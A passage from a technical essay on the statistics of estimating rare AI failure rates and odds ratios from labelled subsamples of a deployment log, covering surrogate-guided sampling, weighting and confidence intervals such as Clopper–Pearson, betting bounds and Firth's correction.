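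The developer has to estimate the curve from a pilot sample. For survival models, where the method is much the same, Agassi and colleagues recommend a uniform pilot sample with at most about five non-events per event. They advise against computing the curve directly from that pilot, because it can include records with tiny optimal probabilities, and dividing by those makes the calculation unstable. Instead, they draw a second small sample using the estimated optimal probabilities and compute the curve from that.

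They also object to Wang's assumption that events become rarer as the data grow, and instead derive their results for a failure rate that converges to a small positive number. For a log of fixed size, the two assumptions are different approximations to the same situation, and both require a reasonable number of failures.

### A log has no outcomes

All of these designs require the outcome of every record, because they were designed to save computing time rather than labeling. Wang says that sampling for rare events won't work without looking at the outcomes, since it would probably miss the events. To use any of these designs directly, the developer would have to label ten million turns to pick out 1,000 failures.

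Medical researchers face a similar problem when a hospital has diagnosis codes for every patient but an expert needs several minutes with each chart to determine who really had a disease. *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters* describes the usual approach, *two-phase sampling*, which collects easily obtained data on everyone and data that takes more work to obtain on a chosen subset. The easily obtained stand-in for the true outcome is called a *surrogate*. For a deployment log, it could be a judge's verdict or a risk score.

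### Letting a judge choose what to label

Suppose a judge reads the whole log, catches all 1,000 failures and wrongly flags one harmless turn in a thousand. A regression on its verdicts would give an odds ratio of about 2.7 instead of 20.4, because false alarms would add about 10 flags to the 20 real failures in very long conversations but about 10,000 to the 980 elsewhere.

The same verdicts are much more useful for choosing what to label. The judge flags about 11,000 turns, so the developer could label all of them, find every failure and still have 9,000 of the 20,000 budgeted labels left. This achieves the case-keeping design within budget, although the developer also has to pay to run the judge on ten million turns. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* similarly found that the best designs for health records oversampled people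 with the less common value of the error-prone variable.

A real judge will miss some failures. If it misses a tenth of them in both groups, the odds ratio hardly changes, because both failure rates fall by the same proportion. A judge that misses a larger share of failures under the condition being studied can bias the odds ratio much more. If it misses half of the 20 failures in long conversations but none elsewhere, the estimated odds ratio falls to about 10.

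The remaining 9,000 labels can protect against this. Very long conversations contain slightly fewer than 10,000 unflagged turns, so labelling 8,000 of them would find about 8 of the 10 missed failures. The last 1,000 labels could go to unflagged turns elsewhere, so that every record has some chance of selection. But a single failure found there would have a weight of about 10,000 and would outweigh the 980 already found combined.

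The estimate itself can also use the judge's verdicts. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (2025), for example, combines surrogate outcomes for every record with true outcomes for a subset.

### Putting the risk score in place of the outcome

If running a judge on the whole log costs too much, the developer still has the risk score. Yang, Lumley and colleagues (2025), in *Improving optimal subsampling through stratification*, describe a formula by Marks-Anglin and colleagues that replaces the unknown |*y* − *p*| with

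√(*q* − 2*qp* + *p*²),

where *p* is the chance of failure given the regression's features, and *q* is the chance given those features and the surrogate. This is the square root of the average value of (*y* − *p*)². When failures are rare, it is close to √*q*. So the best design combines two rules from earlier sections: sample in proportion to the square root of risk, and favour records with unusual features.

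To apply this to the invented log, we need to know how the score works in very long conversations. Suppose it marks 1% of turns as high-risk and catches 80% of failures, whatever the length of the conversation. Crossing score with length gives four strata, and the formula leads to roughly this allocation:

| Stratum | Turns | Failures | Labels | Expected failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long, high-risk | 100 | 16 | 100 | 16 |
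| Very long, all other scores | 9,900 | 4 | 3,100 | 1.3 |
| Other conversations, high-risk | 99,900 | 784 | 2,800 | 22 |
| Other conversations, all other scores | 9,890,100 | 196 | 14,000 | 0.28 |

The leverage sample gave an infinite odds ratio 37.5% of the time. This design practically never does, because its samples include failures from both groups. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.5 for the log odds ratio, roughly twice that from the full deployment log, so the estimate of the effect of length is rough but usable.

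The estimates are less smoothly distributed than the formula implies. About three-quarters of samples contain no failure from the last stratum, and their odds ratios centre on about 25. Most of the other samples contain one such failure, with a weight of about 700, and their odds ratios centre on about 13.

This design needs weights. Without them, the odds ratio would be about 4, because the sample includes all the high-risk turns from very long conversations but few from other conversations, and high-risk turns are the most likely to fail. Adding the score to the regression would not adequately replace the weights, because the length coefficient would then compare turns with the same score. If long conversations cause failures that the score detects, that comparison would remove part of the effect of length.

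### An experiment with HIV records

Yang and colleagues tested surrogate-based designs on data from 1,595 people with HIV at a clinic in Tennessee. The outcome, an AIDS-defining illness within ten years of starting treatment, occurred in 6% of the patients. The surrogate was the clinic's routine records, which were correct for 83% of the patients who had the outcome and 90% of those who did not. Because researchers had checked every chart, Yang and colleagues could compare each design's results with those from a regression on the full, correct data.

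The researchers used each design to choose 200 charts to check, estimated how age and immune-cell count affected the risk of illness, and repeated this 1,000 times. One design used the surrogate formula to calculate a separate sampling probability for each patient. Another sorted patients into 18 strata by surrogate, age and cell count, and used Neyman allocation based on each record's estimated influence on the coefficients. Both used some of the 200 charts for a pilot. Case-control sampling on the surrogate, a simpler design, needed no pilot.

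The stratified design had the lowest error among the designs that did not require the true outcomes when the pilot had 100 or 125 charts, but it did worse than simple case-control sampling when the pilot had 75. A pilot of 75 random patients would contain only four or five true cases, which is very little information for setting 18 sampling rates.

Stratifying helped because it fixes how many records come from each group. If each record enters the sample independently, that number varies by chance, which adds to the error. But strata become harder to manage as the regression gains coefficients. In simulations with seven features instead of three, stratifying had a much smaller advantage over sampling each record independently with its own probability. When the surrogate was inaccurate and the pilot small, the stratified design had the highest error of the designs compared.

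The outcome in the clinic study was about 600 times as common as failures are in the invented log, so the experiment supports the general approach more than it supports any particular pilot size.

### Formulas without outcomes

Some methods draw the main sample without using outcomes or a surrogate. *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints* (2019) uses labels from only a small pilot to choose the main sample. For logistic regression, its method in effect replaces |*y* − *p*| with its typical size for a record with those features, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The paper found that this performed about as well as methods that use every outcome.

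That finding probably doesn't hold for very rare failures unless the features predict them well. With length as the only feature, the formula for the length coefficient allocates about 3,600 of the 20,000 labels to very long conversations and 16,400 to the rest. On average, the sample would contain about seven failures from very long conversations and 1.6 from the rest. About a fifth of samples would contain no failures from the rest, so their estimated odds ratio would be infinite.

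An outcome-free design makes the analysis simpler. If the chance of selection depends only on features in the regression, then failures and harmless turns with the same features are equally likely to enter the sample, so an unweighted fit needs no correction if the model is right. *Unweighted estimation based on optimal sample under measurement constraints* (2022) uses unweighted fits to get more precise estimates from the same samples.

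Park and Lee (2026), in *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints*, aim for accurate predictions rather than accurate coefficients. For logistic regression, their formula reduces to the square root of the logistic version of leverage. They tested it on 3,425 patient records, about 5% from patients who had suffered a stroke, with no surrogate and a pilot sample of 300. With 200 further labels, the model had a 75.3% chance of ranking a random stroke patient above a random other patient, compared with 71.4% for a uniform sample. With 400 further labels, the gap narrowed to 79.6% versus 78.8%.

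Their pilot would have contained about 15 strokes. A pilot of 300 random turns from the invented log would contain an average of 0.03 failures, too few for any formula to use, so the pilot needs a surrogate as well. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) proposes using surrogates to choose which charts to review when the outcome is rare. *SAT*, a two-wave method for estimating associations in health records, also includes a surrogate-guided step. With the four strata above, a pilot of all 100 high-risk turns from very long conversations and 1,900 high-risk turns from elsewhere would contain about 16 failures in the first group and 15 in the second.

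## Confidence intervals for the overall failure rate

The even split of labels between high-risk and low-risk turns usually yields about 80 failures in the first group and none in the second, so the estimate is 800. The textbook 95% interval around it runs from about 625 to 975 and misses the true total of 1,000. Safer intervals are much wider. All these intervals assume correct labels. If a judge supplies the labels, its error rates add further uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for this case.

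### Equal weights

Suppose a uniform sample of *n* turns contains *x* failures. Write *p̂* for *x*/*n* and *z* for 1.96. Four intervals are in common use:

- The normal interval is *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).
- The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate *r* that lies within *z* standard errors of *p̂*, with the standard error calculated from *r* instead of *p̂*. Solving for *r* gives (*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*)).
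- The Jeffreys interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½. Its lower limit is zero if *x* is zero.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval starts at the rate that would give *x* or more failures 2.5% of the time, and ends at the rate that would give *x* or fewer failures 2.5% of the time.

With 20,000 labels, they give these ranges for the number of failures in the invented log, rounded to the nearest ten:

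| Interval | 0 failures found | 2 found | 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −390 to 2,390 | 5,620 to 14,380 |
| Wilson | 0 to 1,920 | 270 to 3,650 | 6,470 to 15,440 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 1,260 | 210 to 3,210 | 6,300 to 15,140 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 1,840 | 120 to 3,610 | 6,110 to 15,440 |

The choice of interval matters a lot when the sample contains zero failures and much less when it contains 20. With 1,000 failures in the log, the normal interval contains the true rate in 86% of samples, Wilson in 94.7%, and Jeffreys and Clopper–Pearson in 98.3%.

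The normal interval's coverage is also erratic. In an example from *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the true rate is 0.5%, and coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 observations to 79.2% with 592. The extra observation raises the expected count to 2.96, just above the upper end of the interval that a single event produces, so intervals from samples with one event now exclude the true rate, as those from samples with none already did. The same drop would occur in our log if it held 1,480 failures instead of 1,479. The paper also shows that coverage can be as low as 87.5% when the expected count is at least 5, which textbooks often treat as enough for the normal interval, and can be 92.6% when it is at least 10.

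They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for small samples, partly because both have good coverage on average over all possible rates. Rare failures are at the extreme low end of that range, where both intervals have poor coverage at some rates. If the log held 1,300 failures, about 7% of samples would contain none. The Jeffreys interval for those samples would end at 1,260, below the true count, and its overall coverage would be about 91%. If the log held only 88 failures, Wilson's coverage would be about 84%, because a sample with a single failure gives an interval that starts just above 88.

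The coverage of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval never falls below 95%. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on that guarantee. A developer making a safety claim from two failures probably should insist on it, and the interval is only modestly wider at such low counts.

### The rule of three

A sample with no failures still limits how common failures can be. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* labels contain no failures is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

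(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05
*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. With 20,000 labels and no failures, the upper limit is 1.5 in 10,000, or 1,500 failures in the log. Clopper–Pearson gives 1,840 because it allots half of the 5% error to the lower limit, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

### Unequal weights

With unequal weights, write *w* for a record's weight, *y* for its label and *r̂* for the Hájek (ratio) estimate of the failure rate. This estimate divides one sum by another, and both vary from sample to sample, so its variance has no simple exact formula. In a large sample, though, the error in *r̂* is approximately the sum of *w*(*y* − *r*) divided by the size of the log. This *linearisation* leads to

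variance of *r̂* ≈ sum of (*w*(*y* − *r̂*))² / (sum of *w*)².

Dobi and colleagues use a version of this formula that counts views, and report *r̂* ± 1.96 standard errors each day. The formula applies when records are drawn independently. If the developer fixes the number of labels in each stratum, the stratified formula used earlier to plan the sample applies instead, with failure rates estimated from the labels.

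In the usual even-split sample, the 80 high-risk failures contribute about 7,900 to the estimated variance of the total. The low-risk stratum contributes nothing, because the sample contains no failures there. The estimated standard error is therefore 89, while the true standard error is 454. The resulting interval, 800 ± 1.96 × 89, runs from 625 to 975.

The normal interval works when the estimate is the sum of many contributions, with none dominant, and the sample includes enough of the records that cause most of the variance. The even split usually fails the second condition because its sample usually contains no low-risk failures. Over repeated samples, its normal interval contains the true total only about half the time, compared with about 81% under Neyman allocation.

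Dobi and colleagues also flag days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. This check helps with failures in the sample but can't reveal failures the sample missed. The bootstrap has the same limitation because it only reuses sampled records. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes similar data in auditing, where errors in accounts and vote counts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which can make parametric approximations very inaccurate.

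### Exact limits for each stratum

All the weights within a stratum are equal, so the developer can calculate Clopper–Pearson limits for each stratum and add them up. By the rule of three, 10,000 low-risk labels with no failures are consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 2,970 failures over 9,900,000 turns.

A combined interval has to allow for errors in both strata. Each stratum has a lower and an upper limit, and the chance that at least one of the four limits is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, that sum is 5%. The intervals are then 610 to 1,020 failures for the high-risk stratum and 0 to 4,340 for the low-risk stratum. Adding the limits gives an interval of about 610 to 5,360 failures for the whole log.

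Dividing the 5% unevenly gives a narrower interval. The low-risk upper limit adds by far the most width, so it should get most of the error allowed for upper limits. If the developer allows 2.4% for that limit and 0.1% for the high-risk upper limit, and does the reverse for the lower limits, the interval becomes 630 to 4,810. The developer must choose this division before seeing the labels, because the guarantee would not hold if they picked the most favorable division afterwards.

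The table compares typical samples from three designs, using the same division for both stratified ones:

| Design | Failures found, high-risk / low-risk | Normal interval | Interval with guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 in total | −390 to 2,390 | 120 to 3,610 |
| Neyman | 27 / 0 | 510 to 1,110 | 530 to 3,630 |
| Even split | 80 / 0 | 625 to 975 | 630 to 4,810 |

The even split gives an upper limit a third higher than the uniform sample's, even though it yields forty times as many failures. The upper limit depends mainly on how many low-risk turns the developer has checked, and the uniform sample includes about 19,800 of them. Stratifying helps much more with the lower limit, which rises from 120 to over 500. The even split is a poor design for supporting a claim that the model fails at most a given number of times. Neyman allocation does nearly as well as uniform sampling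 on the upper limit and far better on the lower one.

### Bounds for individual weights

Exact stratum limits need groups of records with equal weights. If every record has its own weight, the developer can use bounds that hold for any set of values within a known range. The oldest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives this 95% interval for the average of *n* values between 0 and 1:

average ± √(ln(40) / (2*n*)).

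With 20,000 labels, the half-width is 0.96 percentage points. If the sample contained two failures, the upper limit for the log would be about 97,000 failures. The interval is this wide because the formula allows for the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 could have, while the actual variance is tiny when failures are rare.

*Empirical Bernstein* bounds estimate the variance from the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive one with a half-width of

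(ln(40) + *V* × (−ln(1 − *λ*) − *λ*)) / (*nλ*).

Here *V* is the sum of squared differences between each label and the running average of the labels before it, and *λ* is a tuning number between 0 and 1. In the full version, *λ* can change as labels arrive if it depends only on earlier labels. In large samples with many failures, a well-tuned bound extends about 2.72 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for the normal interval and 2.96 for an older empirical Bernstein bound by Maurer and Pontil. With two failures in 20,000 labels and *λ* = ½, the upper limit is about 5,100.

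Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get tighter intervals by treating each candidate rate as a gambling game. To test whether the true rate is as high as *r*, start with $1 and bet that it is lower. After each label, multiply the money by

1 + *b*(*r* − *y*),

where *b* is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the label. A harmless record earns a little money and a failure loses a lot. If the true rate is exactly *r*, the game is fair, and a theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance of ever reaching $20 at no more than 5%. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against *r*. The interval consists of all the rates that the gambler has failed to rule out. For a two-sided interval, the gambler puts half the money on the rate being lower and half on its being higher, so each half has to grow fortyfold.

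The largest allowed bet is 1/(1 − *r*). With this bet, each harmless record multiplies the money by 1/(1 − *r*), so after *n* of them the money reaches $20 when (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, which is the equation behind the rule of three. But a single failure would reduce the money to zero, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping bets at a half or three-quarters of the maximum. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the same method.

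Clopper–Pearson is better for yes-or-no labels with equal weights. With two failures, even the best constant bet, chosen with hindsight, would give an upper limit of about 4,300, compared with 3,610 from Clopper–Pearson. Betting is more useful when the weights differ between records or when the developer wants to check results along the way.

### How the largest weight enters

For a weighted sample, the calculation uses *yw*/500 in place of the label *y*, where *w* is the record's weight and 500 is the weight every record would have in a uniform sample. The average of these values estimates the failure rate. In the even split, a high-risk failure counts as 10/500 = 0.02 and a low-risk failure as 990/500 = 1.98.

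Hoeffding's half-width is proportional to *B*, the largest possible value. In the betting game, *b* must stay below about 1/*B*, or one heavily weighted failure could leave the gambler in debt. Smaller bets make money more slowly, so it takes more harmless records to rule out a given rate. The limit depends on the largest weight a failure could have had, even if no failure was sampled.

Suppose the developer draws records one at a time, with replacement, choosing between the strata at random in the intended proportions. With bets at three-quarters of the maximum, typical samples without a low-risk failure give these upper limits:

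| Low-risk labels | Low-risk weight | *B* | Upper limit on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,664 (Neyman) | 594 | 1.19 | 3,750 |
| 10,000 | 990 | 1.98 | 5,670 |
| 990 | 10,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

The upper limit grows almost in proportion to the largest weight. A sampling floor therefore affects the guaranteed interval even more directly than it affects the standard error.

### Sampling without replacement

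*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the betting method to weighted samples in which no record comes up twice. In the paper's setting, an auditor estimates what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. Checking a transaction takes skilled work, but an AI system gives each one a score of unknown accuracy. Estimating a failure rate from a deployment log is the special case in which every transaction has the same value and is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

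After each check, the method updates the selection probabilities and the number of remaining failures it is testing. If the candidate total is 1,000 failures and the developer has already found 80, the next bet is on whether the remaining turns contain 920. The interval shrinks to the exact answer as the sample approaches the whole log, but this helps little when the developer labels one turn in 500. The method also allows checks in batches, which would suit a team of annotators.

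Here too, the interval's width depends on the largest ratio between a record's share of the total and its chance of selection. Auditors can keep this ratio low by sampling transactions in proportion to their value. Every turn in a log counts equally, so the same rule gives uniform sampling. Sampling risky turns more often raises the ratio for all the others.

Shekhar and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to value times score works very well if the score is always close to the true misstatement, for instance within 10%. No risk score for rare failures is nearly that accurate. For scores of unknown quality, they adjust each observation by a multiple of the difference between the record's score and the expected score, and they choose the multiple using earlier draws. The adjustment averages zero, so it can't invalidate the interval.

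In their simulations with 200 transactions, this adjustment greatly reduced the number of checks when scores and misstatements were highly correlated. For a uniform sample of the invented log, it would reduce the variance by only about 0.6%. More than 99% of the turns that the score marks as high-risk are harmless, so the score's correlation with failure is only about 0.08.

### Repeated turns by the same user

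Which users the failures came from matters a great deal if the developer samples users and labels all their turns, but not if the developer samples individual turns at random and asks only about this log.

Suppose each of the 500,000 users in the log has 20 turns. The budget then covers 1,000 users. If the 1,000 failures come from 1,000 different users, the standard error is about 707, as before. If 50 users have 20 failures each, it is about 3,160, and 90% of samples contain no failures at all. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

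1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of turns per user and *ρ* is the correlation between labels from the same user. In the second case *ρ* is 1 and the design effect is 20, so 20,000 labels are worth only 1,000 independent ones.

To allow for this in the linearised variance, the developer should sum *w*(*y* − *r̂*) over each user's turns before squaring. The developer should also apply the rule of three to users rather than turns. If 1,000 sampled users have no failures, up to 3 in 1,000 users could still be affected. That is up to 1,500 users in the whole log and, at 20 turns each, up to 30,000 failures.

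Clustering also matters for claims about future use, regardless of how the developer drew the sample. Even with every turn labelled, the estimate of the underlying rate would have a relative standard error of about 3% if the failures came from 1,000 users and about 14% if they came from 50. Sharma and colleagues could not link conversations to users, so their narrow interval for false beliefs can't account for this uncertainty.

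### Repeated looks

A 95% interval is designed for a single look at the data. A developer who publishes a separate interval every day for a month should expect one or two of the 30 to miss the true rate, and has about a 79% chance of at least one miss. If the developer instead keeps adding labels to one sample and recalculates a normal interval ten times at equal steps, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%, even when the normal approximation is good. Stopping as soon as the result looks reassuring makes the developer more likely to report an interval that misses.

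Betting intervals solve this problem for a growing sample from a fixed log, because Ville's inequality covers all sample sizes at once. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a *confidence sequence*. The developer could label 1,000 turns at a time and stop once the upper limit falls below a target, without losing the 95% guarantee. Shekhar and colleagues similarly stop their audits once the interval is narrow enough.

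The usual betting interval assumes a constant failure rate, but the true rate behind a daily metric may change. One option is to divide the 5% error probability among the 30 days. With 20,000 uniform labels a day and no failures, this raises each day's Clopper–Pearson upper limit from 1,840 to about 3,550 failures per 10 million.

Pinterest averages its daily estimates over seven days. Dobi and colleagues calculate that comparing two separate weeks gives an 80% chance of detecting a relative change of about

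0.76 × (half-width of the daily interval) / (failure rate).

For the three policy areas they describe, this is between 5% and 6.5%, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. With a uniform sample of 20,000 turns a day from logs like ours, we could only detect a rough doubling of the rate. Neyman allocation would lower the detectable change to about 57%, though both figures rely on a normal approximation with few failures.

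The formula also assumes that errors on different days are independent. If the correlation were 0.3 between neighbouring days, 0.09 between days two apart, and so on, the standard error of a weekly average would be about 30% larger than the formula gives. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

Pinterest alerts staff when a weekly change exceeds the detectable size. Under the formula's assumptions, chance alone would trigger an alert in about 0.5% of comparisons, but a real change of exactly that size would trigger one only half the time. After an alert, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting that the rate has changed.

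## Confidence intervals for regression coefficients

The normal 95% interval for the odds ratio of very long conversations can be unreliable if the standard error is too small, or if the sample contains so few failures that the estimate is far from normally distributed or even infinite.

### Gao's interval for leverage samples

Gao (2016), in *Confidence Intervals for Algorithmic Leveraging in Linear Regression*, constructs intervals for a linear regression fitted to a leverage sample. Gao assumes that *y* = *Xβ* + *ε*, where the errors *ε* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation *σ*. Let *W* be a square table with the records' weights on its diagonal and a zero for every record outside the sample. The weighted regression gives

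*β̂* = (*X*′*WX*)^(−1)*X*′*Wy*
= *β* + (*X*′*WX*)^(−1)*X*′*Wε*.

Now hold the drawn sample fixed, so that *W* is constant and only *ε* is random. Each estimated coefficient is then its true value plus a weighted sum of errors, and the variance is

*σ*²(*X*′*WX*)^(−1)*X*′*W*²*X*(*X*′*WX*)^(−1).

A weighted sum of normal errors is exactly normal, however few errors it contains. If the developer knows *σ*, the 95% interval therefore has exactly 95% coverage for every sample, and so also on average over all samples. The selection probabilities must not depend on the outcomes.

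This is a model-based interval, for the coefficient in the process that generated the log.

In practice, *σ* is unknown. Gao estimates *σ*² by dividing the sum of squared residuals over all *N* records by *N* − *d*, where *d* is the number of coefficients. Coverage is then guaranteed to approach 95% only as the number of draws grows. The proof relies on every record's weight approaching 1, which takes many draws per record, whereas our developer labels one turn in 500. With smaller samples, the method tends to overestimate *σ*, because the weighted fit can't have a smaller sum of squared residuals over the whole log than the full-data fit. The intervals therefore usually err on the safe side, and in Gao's simulations they were generally a little too wide.

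### What changes with failure labels

Gao wanted to save computing time and had every outcome available. A developer with 20,000 labels can't calculate residuals for ten million turns.

Yes-or-no labels also have no single *σ*, because their variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0020 in very long conversations and 0.0001 elsewhere. Suppose the developer had labels for every turn to estimate *σ*, and applied Gao's formula to the leverage sample with 10,000 turns from each group. The estimate of *σ* would be about 0.01, because nearly all turns in the logs come from the group with the smaller variance. The standard error for the difference in failure rates would be 0.014 percentage points, but the correct value is 0.046, so the interval would contain the true difference less than half the time. Estimating *σ* from the 20,000 labelled turns, without weights, would give the right standard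 error here, but only because the two groups have equal numbers of labels.

Sampling by risk score also means that the errors in a fixed sample no longer average zero, because high-risk turns fail more often than other turns from conversations of the same length. Weighting still corrects for this over repeated samples, but Gao's argument about a single fixed sample no longer works.

So the exact finite-sample guarantee does not hold for failure labels. The developer can still use the same form of the variance, with a separate error variance for each record in place of *σ*². Intervals based on it are reliable only if the sample contains enough failures.

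### The sandwich variance

For weighted logistic regression, Wang and colleagues give a variance estimate that uses only the labelled records. With *w* for a record's weight and *p* for its fitted chance of failure, it is

*A*^(−1)*BA*^(−1), where
*A* = sum of *w* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *xx*′
*B* = sum of *w*² × (*y* − *p*)² × *xx*′.

Statisticians call this a *sandwich* variance because *B* sits between two copies of *A*^(−1). The formula uses each record's squared error, (*y* − *p*)², in place of its unknown variance, so it doesn't need a common *σ*.

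If the weights are equal within each length group, they cancel, and the variance of the log odds ratio is again the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For a leverage sample with 20 failures in very long conversations and one elsewhere, the standard error is about 1.02, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.7 to 150. Software that treats a weight of 999 as 999 separate observations would give a standard error of 0.23 and an interval from 13 to 31. *Variance estimation for generalized linear regression with binary outcome* (Etiévant, 2026) warns against using the standard errors from R's basic *glm* command on weighted samples.

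Even the correct formula needs a reasonable number of events. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, it worked well when 15% to 85% of outcomes were positive, but the intervals undercovered when about 95% were positive and negative outcomes were uncommon.

### Sampling noise and outcome noise

The sandwich variance combines two sources of error, which we can separate by writing *w*² as *w*(*w* − 1) + *w*:

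- Sampling noise comes from the part of *B* with *w*(*w* − 1). It is zero for a record that was certain to enter the sample.
- Outcome noise comes from the part with *w*. It estimates the variance that would remain if the developer labelled the whole log.

A confidence interval for the odds ratio in this log only has to account for the noise from subsampling. If the interval is meant to cover the underlying odds ratio, and so to apply to future use under similar conditions, it also has to account for random variation in the log itself.

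This simple split applies when each record enters the sample independently. Etiévant gives a more general version. If the developer fixes the number of labels in each stratum, choosing one record makes the others in that stratum slightly less likely to be chosen, which reduces the sampling noise.

In the earlier design that crosses risk score with conversation length, sampling contributes about 0.194 to the variance of the log odds ratio, and outcome noise contributes about 0.051, a fifth of the total. Wang proved that outcome noise becomes negligible as the sample's share of the data approaches zero. The sample here is only 0.2% of the log, but outcome noise still matters because the sample includes at least 16 of the 20 failures in very long conversations.

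A typical sample from this design contains 17 failures from very long conversations, 22 from high-risk turns elsewhere and none from the remaining stratum. The estimated odds ratio is about 24.

| Target | Correct standard error | Estimated standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio in this log | 0.44 | 0.25 | 15 to 40 |
| Underlying odds ratio | 0.50 | 0.34 | 13 to 48 |

The standard errors are on the log scale. Both intervals contain the true value of 20.4, but their standard errors are too small because the sample has no failures from the stratum that contributes most of the variance. Each interval's coverage is about 90% by a rough calculation.

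The developer can get a safer interval for this log by combining Clopper–Pearson limits from each stratum, as for the overall rate. With the same sample, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 4 to 80. Long conversations are still clearly associated with more failures, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### A simulation of the two-part variance

Etiévant tested the two-part formula on 5,000 simulated groups of 5,000 people. In the rarest setting, 2% of people had the outcome. Each sample included all of these cases and roughly as many non-cases, drawn from two strata. A weighted logistic regression then estimated an intercept and three coefficients. The table compares Etiévant's 95% intervals with intervals from a common "robust" variance that ignores the fixed stratum sizes.

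| Coefficient | Coverage, two-part variance | Coverage, robust variance |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| First feature | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Second feature | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Third feature | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The robust variance was about 50% too large for the intercept and also much too large for the first feature, which determined the strata. R's *survey* package, which accounts for the design, gave nearly the same coverage as the two-part formula.

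These results are encouraging, but each simulated sample contained about 100 cases, all with a weight of 1. The simulation did not test samples like those from the invented log, where one unexpected failure can have a weight of about 700.

### Groups with no failures

Logistic regression has no finite estimate when some combination of features perfectly divides failures from harmless turns, a condition called *separation*. Separation also happens when one group contains no failures, as in 37.5% of leverage samples from the invented log.

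Separation becomes more likely with more features. Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with seven features and about 14 events. Of 1,000 uniform subsamples of 300 records, 903 had no finite estimate. Only about two-thirds of such subsamples would contain no events, so many of the other failures must have come from subsamples with one or two events that the seven features could separate. With 1,200 records, 491 subsamples still had no finite estimate. With sampling based on outcomes, only 8 of 1,000 subsamples had no finite estimate at the smallest sample size, and none did at the larger ones.

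The usual remedy is *Firth's correction*, which adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

penalised log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ ln(determinant of *A*).

The determinant approaches zero as fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so the penalty rules out infinite coefficients. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) notes that the penalty is equivalent to a standard Bayesian prior, the Jeffreys prior. With one yes-or-no feature and equal weights, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a record to each of the four counts. A leverage sample with 20 failures in very long conversations and none elsewhere then gives an odds ratio of about 41 instead of infinity.

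This correction can fail when the regression is weighted. If the developer enters the weight of 999 directly, the half-record is added to a group that appears to contain 9,990,000 turns, and the odds ratio comes out at about 41,000. The leverage sample doesn't need weights for this regression, so the developer should leave them out.

Firth's correction also pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half, which matters when failures are rare. If the sample has one failure among the 10,000 other turns, the fit predicts 1.5 failures. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) uses a further adjustment called FLIC, which shifts the intercept until the average prediction matches the observed event rate and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

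Even when the estimate is finite, a normal-approximation interval is a poor choice because the likelihood is so lopsided. To compute a *profile-likelihood interval* instead, we pair each candidate value of *β* with the baseline *α* that fits best alongside it. The interval contains every *β* whose log-likelihood, computed this way, is within 1.92 (half of 1.96²) of the maximum. The same method works with Firth's penalised likelihood.

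For a single yes-or-no feature, the developer can also use an exact method. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of labels in the two groups and 21 failures, 20 of them in the very long group. If failures are rare and the true odds ratio is *R*, each failure has a chance of about *R*/(1 + *R*) of belonging to the very long group. Clopper–Pearson limits for that chance convert into limits for *R*.

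For leverage samples with 20 failures in very long conversations, the methods give these 95% intervals for the odds ratio:

| Method | 0 failures elsewhere | 1 elsewhere | 2 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 2.7 to 150 | 2.3 to 43 |
| Profile likelihood | 9.9 to infinity | 4.2 to 360 | 2.9 to 63 |
| Firth, profile likelihood | 5.7 to 5,200 | 3.5 to 120 | 2.6 to 41 |
| Exact | 4.9 to infinity | 3.2 to 830 | 2.4 to 88 |

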